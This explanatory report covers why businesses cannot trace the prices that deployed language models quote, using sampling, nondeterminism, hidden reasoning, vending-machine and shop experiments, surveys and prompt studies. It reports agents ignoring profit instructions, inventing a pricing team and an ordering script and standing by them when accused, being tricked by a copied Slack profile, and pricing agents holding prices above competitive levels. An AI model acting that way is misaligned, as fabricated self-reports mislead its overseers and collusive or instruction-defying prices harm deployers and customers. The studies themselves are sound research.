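# Why businesses cannot trace the decisions of AI models they deploy, and how non-specialists can audit them

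## What happens between a prompt and a price

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece that is likely to follow. The companies that train these models and sell access to them are providers. A business that uses a model, say to answer customers or draw up quotes, is a deployer, and it has usually had no part in the training. The deployer gives the model instructions in ordinary language, called a prompt. The context is everything the model receives, including the prompt and anything else the surrounding software supplies, such as fetched documents, the result of a stock lookup or earlier messages.

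A deployer can write every sentence of a prompt and still not be able to explain why the model gave a particular answer. Careful wording makes surprising answers rarer, but the difficulty comes from how the model generates text from the prompt.

Take an invented example. A print shop has an assistant on its website, and the owner wants every quote to be cost plus 30%. A customer asks for a job that costs the shop $350, so the rule gives $455. The assistant quotes $412. That is $43 too little, and it works out to a markup of about 17.7%, a figure that appears nowhere in the owner's instructions. The owner wrote four passages of the context:

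- a price list
- the markup rule
- a line telling the assistant to "stay competitive"
- a few sample quotes

The shop's software then fetched a fifth passage, the customer's past emails, which the owner did not choose and may never have read.

Several explanations fit the $412 price, and the number alone doesn't favor any of them. The assistant may have interpreted "stay competitive" as permission to give a discount. The sample quotes might date from a year when prices were lower, or the customer might once have mentioned another shop's price. The assistant might also have made an arithmetic mistake.

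### From text to a number

The software first splits the context into tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, part of a rare one, a punctuation mark, or a few digits. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. Providers split text differently, so "$412" might be two tokens (the dollar sign and the digits) or more.

The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the lists using the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusted gradually to improve the model's predictions. Nobody set the weights by hand, and no single weight stands for "30%". The layers also mix information between positions in the text. By the last layer, the last token's list can reflect anything in the context, so the markup rule, the sample quotes and the emails all affect it at once.

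From that final list the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, and *T* is a setting called the temperature. The software then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top candidates, and a high one spreads it out. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

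Suppose the assistant has written "Your total comes to $" and only three continuations are plausible. The probabilities below are calculated from invented scores.

| Next token | Score | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 455 | 2.0 | 53% | 67% | 100% |
| 412 | 1.6 | 35% | 30% | 0% |
| 399 | 0.5 | 12% | 3% | 0% |

At temperature 1, this shop would quote $412 about one time in three, even though $455 is more likely. The $412 quote may therefore have been an unlucky draw from a context that favors the right price. Or something in the context may have given 412 the highest score, and then most customers like this one will get the same discount. The owner can't tell which happened from a single quote, and the two problems need different fixes.

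After the software picks a token, it adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again to pick the next one. Early picks therefore constrain later ones. If the reply happens to open with "As a returning customer", a discount becomes more likely. Many current models also write a long passage of working, called reasoning text, before they answer. In OpenAI's reasoning models, this can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to the company's guide. Models that write reasoning text often work out the price there, then mostly copy it into the reply to the customer.

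The deployer does not always control the temperature. According to *Thinking Mode*, a documentation page from the Chinese provider DeepSeek, the temperature setting has no effect when its models write reasoning text. The setting causes no error, to preserve compatibility with older software, so a deployer who enters zero could still believe that it works.

### Why the markup rule is not a line of code

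In an ordinary program, the markup would be one line, price = cost × 1.30. For a cost of 350, that line would give 455 every time. If the program produced 412 instead, someone could step through the code and find the error.

The same rule in a prompt has no such place, because it becomes a handful of tokens among hundreds or thousands. Those tokens raise the scores of some continuations and lower others, as the tokens of the emails do. Training has made current models good at following instructions, so they usually follow the rule. But the rule works by shifting probabilities, and other text can shift them back.

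*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a 2025 position paper by Holtzman and Tan, describes language models as "trained rather than programmed". It recounts an experiment with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A program that can shift by 3 can shift by any number, but the models in the experiment handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, and did far worse with the rest. Those models are now old, and a current one would probably get 350 × 1.30 right. But their success depended on what the training text had contained, a pattern of failure that no written procedure would produce. Holtzman and Tan also imagine a comma that a person would consider meaningless but that a model has learned to associate with right answers. A deployer who proofreads a prompt for sense would overlook it.

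Another weakness of the print shop's prompt is that "cost plus 30%" and "stay competitive" conflict whenever a rival charges less. A programmer writing these rules in code would have had to ask the owner which instruction takes priority. In a prompt, the conflict can go unresolved for months, and the outcome for each customer depends on the model's weights and whatever else is in the context.

Some assistants are agents, meaning that the model takes a series of actions with tools. An agent can use a calculator for the multiplication, and that one step then runs as a program. The model still produces the calculator's inputs and the price in the reply token by token, as described above.

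### What the owner did not write or cannot see

The emails are the easiest missing information to recover. They entered the model's context automatically, as the result of a stock lookup would. The owner can read them afterwards if the shop's software keeps a log, which is a record of inputs, tool calls and outputs. Without a log, nobody can be sure what the model read on the day of the quote.

The provider's contributions are harder to inspect. A provider can put its own instructions ahead of the deployer's without disclosing them. It can also change which model a name refers to. OpenAI's list of model names, for example, includes both "gpt-5.5" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23". The dated name refers to one fixed version, but a provider can switch an undated name to a newer version while the deployer's prompt and settings stay the same. Providers also shut down old versions. The same list gives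 August 10, 2026 as the shutdown date for two models with "latest" in their names. After a shutdown, a business can no longer rerun an old quote on the model that produced it.

The weights of a rented model stay on the provider's servers. Some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, but an owner who opened the file would find billions of numbers and no sentences about printing.

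Most deployers cannot read the model's reasoning text, which seems like the natural place to find out why the assistant said $412. In a longer conversation, that text can also become part of the context for the next answer. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models feed the available reasoning from earlier turns into later ones, in a form that the deployer can pass along but not read. So if a customer chats with the assistant before asking for a price, the context behind the quote may contain a passage that nobody at the shop can read.

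An owner might sensibly test the system by changing one part of the conversation to see whether the price changes. From GPT-6.2 onwards, however, the system drops a piece of hidden reasoning if someone has edited the text before it, for instance by rewriting an earlier tool result. The test would then remove hidden reasoning as well as change the text. A field in the response lists what the system removed, but the owner has to know to check it.

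### Who shows the reasoning text

In late 2026 the leading American providers withhold the full reasoning text of their hosted models. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for deployers of its Claude models, says that no setting returns it. Google's *Gemini thinking* says Google provides summaries and an encrypted version, and xAI's *Model Capabilities* says the reasoning of its Grok models is encrypted too. According to Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, current Grok models return only a summary. DeepSeek returns the full text, as does gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published for others to run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the company's hosted models will not offer the full text "for the time being".

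| Model | Full reasoning text | Reasoning summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | No | On request for current models; on by default for some older ones |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | No | On request; may first require verification of the business |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | No | On request; may come back empty |
| Grok (xAI, Strands Agents) | Encrypted | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | Yes, in a separate field | Not needed |
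| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Yes | Not needed |

Here, "on request" means through a setting in the software that calls the model. A shop owner who bought a finished assistant may have no access to that setting and would have to ask the vendor. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes one exception that needs no code, a web tool called Agent Studio with a panel that shows the summaries by default. The page's introduction says users can view "the full thinking process", but the text further down explains that the panel holds a summarized version, so a reader who stopped at the introduction would mistake the summary for the original.

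When Anthropic provides a summary of a model's reasoning, a different model from the one the deployer is using writes it. The print shop's owner would have no original to check the summary against. Anthropic states that the summary preserves the key ideas, and perhaps it does, but a passing remark about a rival's price, in the middle of several pages about layout and paper weights, is the kind of detail a summary might leave out.

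Asking the assistant directly can also fail. On several recent Claude models, a request to write out the model's internal reasoning in the reply may be refused under the category "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic directs deployers to the summaries instead.

Providers give different reasons for hiding their models' reasoning. Anthropic mentions preventing misuse. OpenAI describes its rules for discarding hidden reasoning as partly a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. The three largest providers all bill deployers for the full hidden reasoning, not for the shorter summary.

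Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models switched to summaries, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Google made a similar change to Gemini, and developers at businesses objected. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* describes the result as a choice between a top-performing opaque model and a more transparent one. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind replied that the change was "purely cosmetic" and did not affect the model's performance, but the developers' complaint was that they could no longer see where an answer had gone wrong.

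How much they lost depends on whether reasoning text can be believed in the first place, which researchers have tested by experiment.

### Why the same context can give different answers

Chance is only part of the problem, because the same context can produce different quotes even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains the main reason. The company's researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

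All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers diverged further after that.

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first step. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from itself first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1. The researchers added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals, though the exact total is zero.

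The order of the additions can vary between two identical requests because the server is also handling other customers' requests. It processes several requests together in a batch, and the software arranges its additions differently for different batch sizes. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. No text leaks from one customer's request into another's, but the rounding changes, and when two tokens have almost equal scores, that change can decide between them. Thinking Machines Lab found evidence against another popular explanation, that graphics chips do many sums in parallel and finish them in an unpredictable order. It ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip and got exactly the same result each time.

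So the print shop's quote can depend, very slightly, on how many other people are using the same server at that moment. It is hard to say how often this would change a price, because the experiment covered one prompt and one model, the answers ran to 1,000 tokens, and the first split was between two phrasings that are both true. A split is less likely in a two-line quote than when the model first writes thousands of tokens of reasoning, where a small difference in wording near the start could lead to a different price.

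The researchers fixed this by rewriting the basic arithmetic routines so that the order of additions stays the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. The new routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 61.5% longer. Later the same month, the developers of the serving software SGLang reduced the average slowdown to 34.35%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Their version also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so answers can repeat even above temperature zero.

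Only whoever runs the server can install these repairs, so a deployer that rents a model has to treat every quote as one draw from a range of possible quotes. It can learn the range by replay, which means running the same context through the same model again, preferably many times. Even if the assistant quotes $412 in all of a thousand replays, its owner still won't know where the discount came from.

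### Three meanings of "why this price?"

An owner who asks why the assistant quoted $412 may want to know which inputs mattered. For example, would the price have been $455 without the emails, or without the words "stay competitive"? Anyone who can change the context and run the model again can find out, even without access to the weights.

The owner may instead want to know which steps the system took, such as whether it opened the current price list or an old one, and whether it fetched the emails before or after it worked out the cost. A log can show this for the steps that leave a record. The reasoning text seems to show the model's own working as well, if the deployer can get the text and it is accurate.

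The question may instead be about what the model computed internally, in the layers between the last token of the context and the first digit of the price. Only someone with the model's weights and a good deal of specialist equipment can examine this, which for most commercial models means the provider.

Holtzman and Tan use a related division from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated what a system does and why, how it does it, and how the physical machinery carries it out. For the quote, the first account might be that the assistant is imitating a salesperson with a returning customer. The second might be that it added 30% and then took something off, or that it started from a sample quote and adjusted it. The third would describe the weights and the signals passing through them. Holtzman and Tan think experiments with prompts are strongest on what the system does, studies of the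 internals are strongest on the machinery, and both help explain how the system does it. Marr's scheme leaves out the log, which concerns the software around the model as much as the model itself. That software matters to a business because an out-of-date price list can produce a wrong quote even when the model works correctly.

People easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. A log may show that the assistant fetched the emails, but this does not prove that they affected the price. If the price rises to $455 whenever the owner deletes the emails, they did affect it, but the owner still does not know whether the assistant matched a rival's offer or rewarded a loyal customer. Even a researcher who traced the discount through the model's layers might be unable to tell the owner which sentence to rewrite.

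## Reports, interviews and surveys from people who run these systems

Businesses rarely publish accounts of prices they couldn't explain. Most of the accounts that exist come from AI companies running experiments on their own premises, or from consultants describing a job. They are good evidence that unexplained prices happen, and of what it is like to deal with one. They can't show how often it happens elsewhere, because nobody counts the assistants that quote correctly for months. They are also weak evidence about causes. An operator who blames a line in the prompt has usually read some messages and guessed. The guess becomes much stronger if changing only that line also changes the prices, but few operators test this.

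### A small shop run by Claude

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, they told the model in its prompt that it owned a vending machine, that it had to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for products and took requests from Anthropic's employees over Slack, a workplace messaging service. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it kept notes to look up later.

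The shop lost money. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal, others wanted cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost. The shop's worth fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Claudius also did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. It kept selling Coke Zero for $3 even after a customer pointed out that the staff fridge beside the shop had the same drink for free.

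Employees also talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, which other people then used to reduce prices it had already quoted. Some people got items for free, including a tungsten cube. One employee questioned a 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

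This case resembles the print shop's. The model was plainly told to make a profit, but its prices went against that instruction. Anthropic has only "speculated" that training the model as a helpful assistant made it too willing to give customers what they asked for. Anthropic had trained the model itself and could read the messages, so it was far better placed than most deployers to investigate. It could have replayed the same requests with a different prompt or a differently trained model, but it reports no such test.

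The explanation for the metal cubes is better supported. A log of tool calls is enough to establish that the agent didn't search before giving the quote. It doesn't explain why the agent didn't search, even though it had a search tool and an instruction to make money.

### Adding procedures and a supervisor

In December 2025, Anthropic published a follow-up with the same main title, *Project Vend*. For the second phase, the company switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius a web browser, customer-tracking software, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Cash set sales targets and decided on requests to treat customers leniently. In one message, it banned Claudius from setting any price with a margin under 50%.

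After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up part of the money from a sale, while these refunds and credits gave up all of it. A manager who tracked only discounts would have seen a large improvement and missed the other losses. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it denied them. It denied more than a hundred, so it must have approved over 800. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money in spite of Cash, its chief executive. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, and the company thinks the two shared many blind spots.

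Anthropic thinks it helped more to change the prompt so that Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before replying to a customer's request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer waits, and both were more realistic.

It is hard to say how much any one change achieved, because the company changed the model, the prompt, the tools and the management in overlapping stages, and the employees grew tired of pressing for deals in the meantime. A shop owner who switches models, rewrites the prompt and adds a calculator in the same week may get better prices but won't find out what was wrong with the old ones.

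The follow-up also describes a third agent, Clothius, which sold custom merchandise, much of it at a decent profit. Hats with the shop's own brand name sold very cheaply, though, and Anthropic writes that "we're not entirely sure why".

### What Andon Labs found in its transcripts

By August 2025, Andon Labs was running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) includes excerpts from the AI agents' conversations and lists giving discounts against explicit instructions as a common mistake.

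In one case, an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. A customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck and was quoted $1. Another customer bought $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. The agent estimated that the goods it had promised would cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue. Someone then asked whether this was financially viable. The agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and eventually canceled the orders.

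This agent opened every message with two scores out of ten, for "Trust" and "Business", because a customer had asked it to. Andon Labs thinks the agent was pursuing high scores far more than profits. If so, the customer's request overrode the deployer's prompt, much as a remark in an old email might have lowered the print shop's quote. The theory fits the transcript, but testing it would require rerunning the conversation without the scores, and Andon Labs doesn't describe doing that.

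The company did trace another bad price to its source. Some users made an exact copy of an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each. The software connecting the agent to Slack passed along only users' names, so the agent had almost no way to tell apart two people with the same name. A non-specialist could confirm this by comparing what the software sent with what a person sees in Slack. No order went through, because a human still had to approve each purchase.

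Andon Labs also tried asking an agent about its prices. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, asked an agent running gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, who made sure that prices were fair to everyone. The agent described a nonexistent pricing and finance team with four roles and said that at least two of them reviewed every price change. It gave four names when Petersson asked for them.

This model's reasoning is visible, so the transcript includes the passage before that last answer. The passage contains a statement that the model has no names and should not invent real ones, followed by four invented names. Someone who saw only the reply would have read a detailed, confident account of how the business set its prices.

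An agent running GPT-5, a stronger model, did much the same when Petersson's colleague Axel asked how it placed orders on Amazon. It described a script that filled the shopping cart. When he questioned it further, it gave the script's name and a list of its inputs. Andon Labs had built no such tool. The agent stuck to the story even when Axel accused it of lying and mentioned a possible shutdown. An owner who asks an assistant how it arrived at $412 could also get a description of steps that never took place.

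Even Andon Labs, a specialist company with seven vending machines, could not read its own logs in full. It could check almost every customer conversation by hand, but not the reasoning and tool calls behind them as well, so it used other models as monitors. To save money, it had them read short, overlapping stretches of messages, and they often lacked the context to judge whether a statement was true. A reasoning model also occasionally reviewed longer stretches of the history. Researchers have since built tools for reviewing such logs, with mixed results.

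The models in these stories are old by now, and current models are unlikely to make mistakes like selling a Cybertruck for a dollar. In June 2026, Petersson said the vending business was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring" (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs had by then moved on to larger businesses, where mistakes are less comic and harder to spot.

### A forgotten policy and some negotiated prices

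One of the larger businesses is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

The best-known incident there involved an employee, but a pricing rule could go wrong in the same way. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. One worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Over several months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no action on the worker's contract. Eventually Andon Labs told the agent to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit.

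Even then, Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. A staff member told the agent that the worker had already received warnings, and after further prompting it agreed to dismiss the worker. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. In a blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company says that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee, and adds that "we had to remind her to act".

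The outcome depended on a policy that was missing from the context until someone asked for it, on a fact that a human supplied, and on how long the humans kept asking. A person who saw only the final recommendation would miss all of this. A markup rule could be missing from the context in the same way. An agent might write the rule in its notes in April and not look it up when preparing quotes in August. An owner who later finds the rule in the notes could easily assume that it shaped those quotes.

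When the shop came up on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, someone asked for logs that separated the humans' decisions from the AI's. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in Luna's voice, responds with the claim that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, including pricing decisions, mostly without human input. That may well be accurate, but after the imaginary pricing team, an agent's description of its own work is a poor replacement for the logs.

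In April 2026 Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona set the menu prices, according to Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm's unusual cafe* (2026). PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes two deals Mona made, one with a customer who paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away and one with a startup that paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name for three months.

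At the exchange rate in the same article, those sums are almost exactly 9,000 and 3,000 Swedish kronor, which makes the coffees 30 kronor each. Such round figures look more like the result of haggling than of a calculation from costs, though we can't tell from them who proposed the prices. To explain such a price, the owner would need the whole conversation with the customer, because each offer and counteroffer was part of the context for the next.

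Mona also placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that staff at Andon Labs think the café's ordering errors are probably due to a limited context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. Older orders would drop out of the context, and the agent would order again. The company could check this for any order by looking at whether the previous order was still in the context when Mona placed the new one.

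### Two accounts from a builder of pricing bots

Small businesses that deploy AI rarely write at length about their failures. Farhan Habib Faraz, a prompt engineer at PowerInAI, has published two posts about pricing bots on dev.to, a site where programmers post their own articles. Both are undated and unverified, and each ends with claims of impressive business results that readers cannot check.

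*The Pricing Bot That Quoted $847 for a $12 Item*, by Faraz, describes a logistics company in Bangladesh that wanted a bot to quote shipping prices over WhatsApp. The price depended on weight, distance and speed, plus surcharges for things like fragile goods and weekend delivery, and discounts that sometimes conflicted.

Faraz started with a one-line prompt asking for the shipping cost, and about 40% of the quotes were right. For a fragile 7 kg parcel to Cox's Bazar, for example, the bot gave the base price and ignored the surcharges. Next came explicit formulas, which grew to more than 200 lines of conditions and still failed on unusual cases. A decision tree with over 400 branches got about a quarter of quotes wrong and took 8 to 12 seconds per answer. The version Faraz settled on was a prompt that made the model work through five stages in order:

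1. Extract the details from the customer's message.
2. Work out the base price.
3. Apply the surcharges.
4. Apply only the largest discount.
5. Check the result against the company's limits.

Faraz puts the error rate after this at under 1%.

Faraz redesigned the bot until errors became rare, which a business could reasonably pay for, but never explains where the $847 quote came from. The quote appears only in the post's title, and the post doesn't describe the customer's request.

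The post also contains its own pricing error. The rules multiply the base price by 1.2 for distances of 51 to 150 km (Zone 2), but Faraz's first worked example, an 80 km express delivery for a corporate customer, omits that step.

| Step | Faraz's example | With the Zone 2 step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 kg at ₹18 per kg | ₹126.00 | ₹126.00 |
| Zone 2, × 1.2 | Missing | ₹151.20 |
| Fragile, × 1.2 | ₹151.20 | ₹181.44 |
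| Weekend, × 1.15 | ₹173.88 | ₹208.66 |
| Corporate discount, × 0.88 | ₹153.01 | ₹183.62 |

The published quote is about ₹31 too low, or one-sixth of the correct price. Any reader with a calculator can find the mistake because the post shows every step. If Faraz had printed only the total of ₹153.01, it would have looked plausible. Having ordinary software do the arithmetic with fixed rules, instead of the model, is a stronger remedy than writing out the steps.

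The second post, Faraz's *The AI That Quoted Customers Their Competitors' Prices*, does identify a cause. An electronics retailer wanted a bot to answer questions about its prices. Faraz gave the bot web search so it could look up the current catalog, and instructed it in the prompt to be "helpful and thorough". Soon after the launch, a customer asked for the price of some Sony headphones. The bot listed the prices at Amazon, Target and Walmart, and then the retailer's own.

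Faraz checked the search results and found that rivals' prices ranked highly. The first fix was an instruction to share only the retailer's prices. It failed because the bot couldn't reliably tell which prices were the retailer's and sometimes refused to answer. Faraz then restricted the search to the retailer's website, and the rivals' prices disappeared from the answers.

This is better evidence than most of what the larger companies offer, because Faraz changed the suspected cause and the problem went away. The test isn't quite clean, because along with restricting the search, Faraz added a rule against mentioning competitors unless a customer asked for a comparison. But a similar instruction had already failed without the restriction, so the search results were very likely what mattered. Faraz also blames the word "thorough", but that is still a guess, since the post doesn't mention a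 trial without it.

Faraz doesn't explain why his tests missed the problem. He tried the bot on forty sample questions before the launch, and everything looked perfect, yet rivals' prices then turned up in most conversations about prices. If even half of the test questions had carried that risk, the chance of forty good answers in a row would have been about one in a trillion. Something must have differed between the tests and real use, perhaps the questions or the search results.

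### How people without training write prompts

Unlike Faraz, most shop owners don't write prompts for a living. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, is an early study of such people. The researchers asked ten people who were not AI experts to improve a chatbot that talks a user through a recipe. The chatbot ran on GPT-3, a much weaker OpenAI model from before ChatGPT.

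The participants worked by trial and error and seldom tested a change systematically. They tended to draw general conclusions from a single success or failure. They also expected the model to take instructions as a person would, so they misjudged which wording would work.

Models now follow instructions far better, so the specific failures in that study are out of date. Trusting one good result is still risky because of the sampling described earlier. If an assistant still gives the wrong price one time in three after a prompt change, an owner who tests it once has a two-in-three chance of seeing the right price and concluding that the problem is solved.

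### What builders mean by transparency

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents and also used them in their own work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer or data scientist, and five had roles like product management and design. The researchers asked the interviewees how they understood transparency and got quite different answers.

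Some wanted a clear statement of what a tool can and can't do, and one of them said that products very rarely come with a list of what they can't do. Another wanted to always know what information an agent had when it made a decision, because "that's where some corruption could happen". A third wanted an audit log of which documents an agent fetched, which tools it chose, and why. Others mentioned diagrams of how the agents pass messages, summaries that would help users trust the system, or open code that would let outsiders reproduce a result.

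Most of these requests concern what an agent read and which steps it took, and a deployer can often supply this information without access to the model's weights. But a fuller record is not always more useful. One participant complained that agents "talk a lot" and produce so much text that it is hard to follow what is going on.

The "catch-22" in the title comes from one participant, who thought transparency was essential for long-term trust but seldom what people cared about at first. Prospective users want proof that a system works, and they ask how it works only after they have come to depend on it. Another participant similarly said that developers usually start thinking about transparency "when things don't go as expected".

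For a small business, the order matters a great deal, because the software has to be keeping a log before anything goes wrong.

Interviews with thirteen people at one company can't show how common these views are. Participants needed at least an intermediate knowledge of generative AI, so even the non-technical ones knew more than the typical shop owner. They could also call on a large company's tools and colleagues. The interviews recorded what people thought about transparency, but did not test whether anyone could trace a particular decision.

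### Surveys of business leaders

Surveys cover more people than interviews, but in much less detail. A survey by Startups.co.uk, a British website for business founders, found that 25% of business leaders struggled to explain AI-generated outputs to stakeholders such as investors and customers, while only 22% could do so easily. TechRadar reported the figures in August 2026 in *Is AI really helping your SMB?*

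TechRadar gives no sample size. A few weeks earlier, O'Sullivan (2026) described what is probably the same survey in *Business founders don’t trust AI, yet half are leaking sensitive data anyway*. For the survey O'Sullivan describes, Startups.co.uk and the accounting software company Sage questioned more than 400 founders, owners and senior executives of British startups.

It is easy to read too much into the 25% figure. TechRadar's headline changes "struggle to explain" to "can't explain what their AI actually does", which is a stronger claim. The coverage was about financial work such as audits and expenses, and did not specifically address quoting prices. The respondents were also rating their own ability, so someone who believes a model's invented reasons and repeats them to an investor would presumably report no difficulty.

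*Finance leaders demand AI transparency as 71 percent reject unexplained decisions* (2026), a press release from Sage, describes a worldwide survey of more than 2,000 senior finance decision-makers. Of these, 71% said they would reject a tool that was right 99% of the time but gave no reasons for its answers. Sage sells AI products to finance departments and advertises them as transparent, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

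The British startups seem to behave differently. TechRadar reports that 85% of small businesses in the survey used AI for somewhat sensitive financial tasks, including those whose leaders struggled to explain the results. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, giving up a tool that already saves an afternoon a week is harder than refusing a hypothetical one.

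In *AI Adoption Research*, a survey by the UK government, which has less commercial interest in the findings, 84% of the businesses using AI reported that people had at least some input into its outputs or checked them. An employee at the print shop who checked the $412 quote against the markup rule would notice the error and could correct it before the customer saw it, but would still not know why the assistant had written $412 or whether the next customer's quote would be wrong too.

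## Experiments that change the prompt and measure the price

Finding the cause of a wrong price requires an experiment, which can be done without looking inside the model. The experimenter changes one phrase or detail in the prompt and keeps the model, the settings and the rest of the context the same. They then run both versions many times, because identical runs vary by chance, and compare the prices. If the prices differ by more than chance can explain, the change caused the difference, since nothing else changed.

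The same test is hard to run on people. A salesperson who heard the same request a hundred times would notice the repetition and remember the earlier answers, whereas a model starts each run with only the context the experimenter supplies.

### Two sellers and two prompts

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; last revised August 2026) used this design to study whether AI agents keep prices high instead of undercutting each other. It also shows how much a few ordinary sentences in a prompt can change a price.

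In their simulated market, two firms sell similar products, and each leaves its pricing to a separate agent running GPT-4. Both agents set a price in each round, and a formula then works out how much each firm sells:

*q*₁ = 100 × exp((2 − *p*₁) / 0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁) / 0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂) / 0.25) + 1]

Here *q*₁ is the first firm's sales, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two prices. The formula has the same form as the one that turns a model's scores into probabilities. A firm that lowers its price gets a larger share of the customers. The 1 at the end of the formula represents people who buy from neither firm. Each unit costs $1 to make, so the firm's profit is (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁.

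Fish and colleagues compare the agents' prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price, which economists call the Bertrand–Nash price, is $1.47. When both firms charge it, neither can earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both firms would charge to maximize their combined profit, is $1.92. The sales figures and the last two rows below follow from the formula.

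| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms charge the competitive price | $1.47 | 47 each | $22.29 each |
| Both firms charge the monopoly price | $1.92 | 36 each | $33.75 each |
| One firm cuts its price | $1.65 | 63 | $41 |
| Its rival stays at the monopoly price | $1.92 | 21 | $19 |

Both firms do well at $1.92, but either could earn more for a while by undercutting the other, so high prices last only if neither does.

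The agents never saw the formula. In each round, an agent's context included its unit cost, a price ceiling, the results of up to 100 earlier rounds, and notes it had written in the previous round. The agents could not message each other, and their instructions did not suggest that they cooperate.

The researchers tested two prompts, P1 and P2, either of which a shop owner could write without expecting the wording to matter much. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. P1 added that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 allowed risky or aggressive prices as a way to gather data, reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and told it to settle on a strategy only once it was confident of earning the most.

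Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each prompt, for 300 rounds a run, and averaged the last 50 rounds. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged $1.69 under P2 and were substantially higher under P1, where they exceeded the monopoly price in some runs. If the prompts made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in 100,000 experiments. Profits under P1 came close to the monopoly level, while under P2 they averaged $28.62 per firm.

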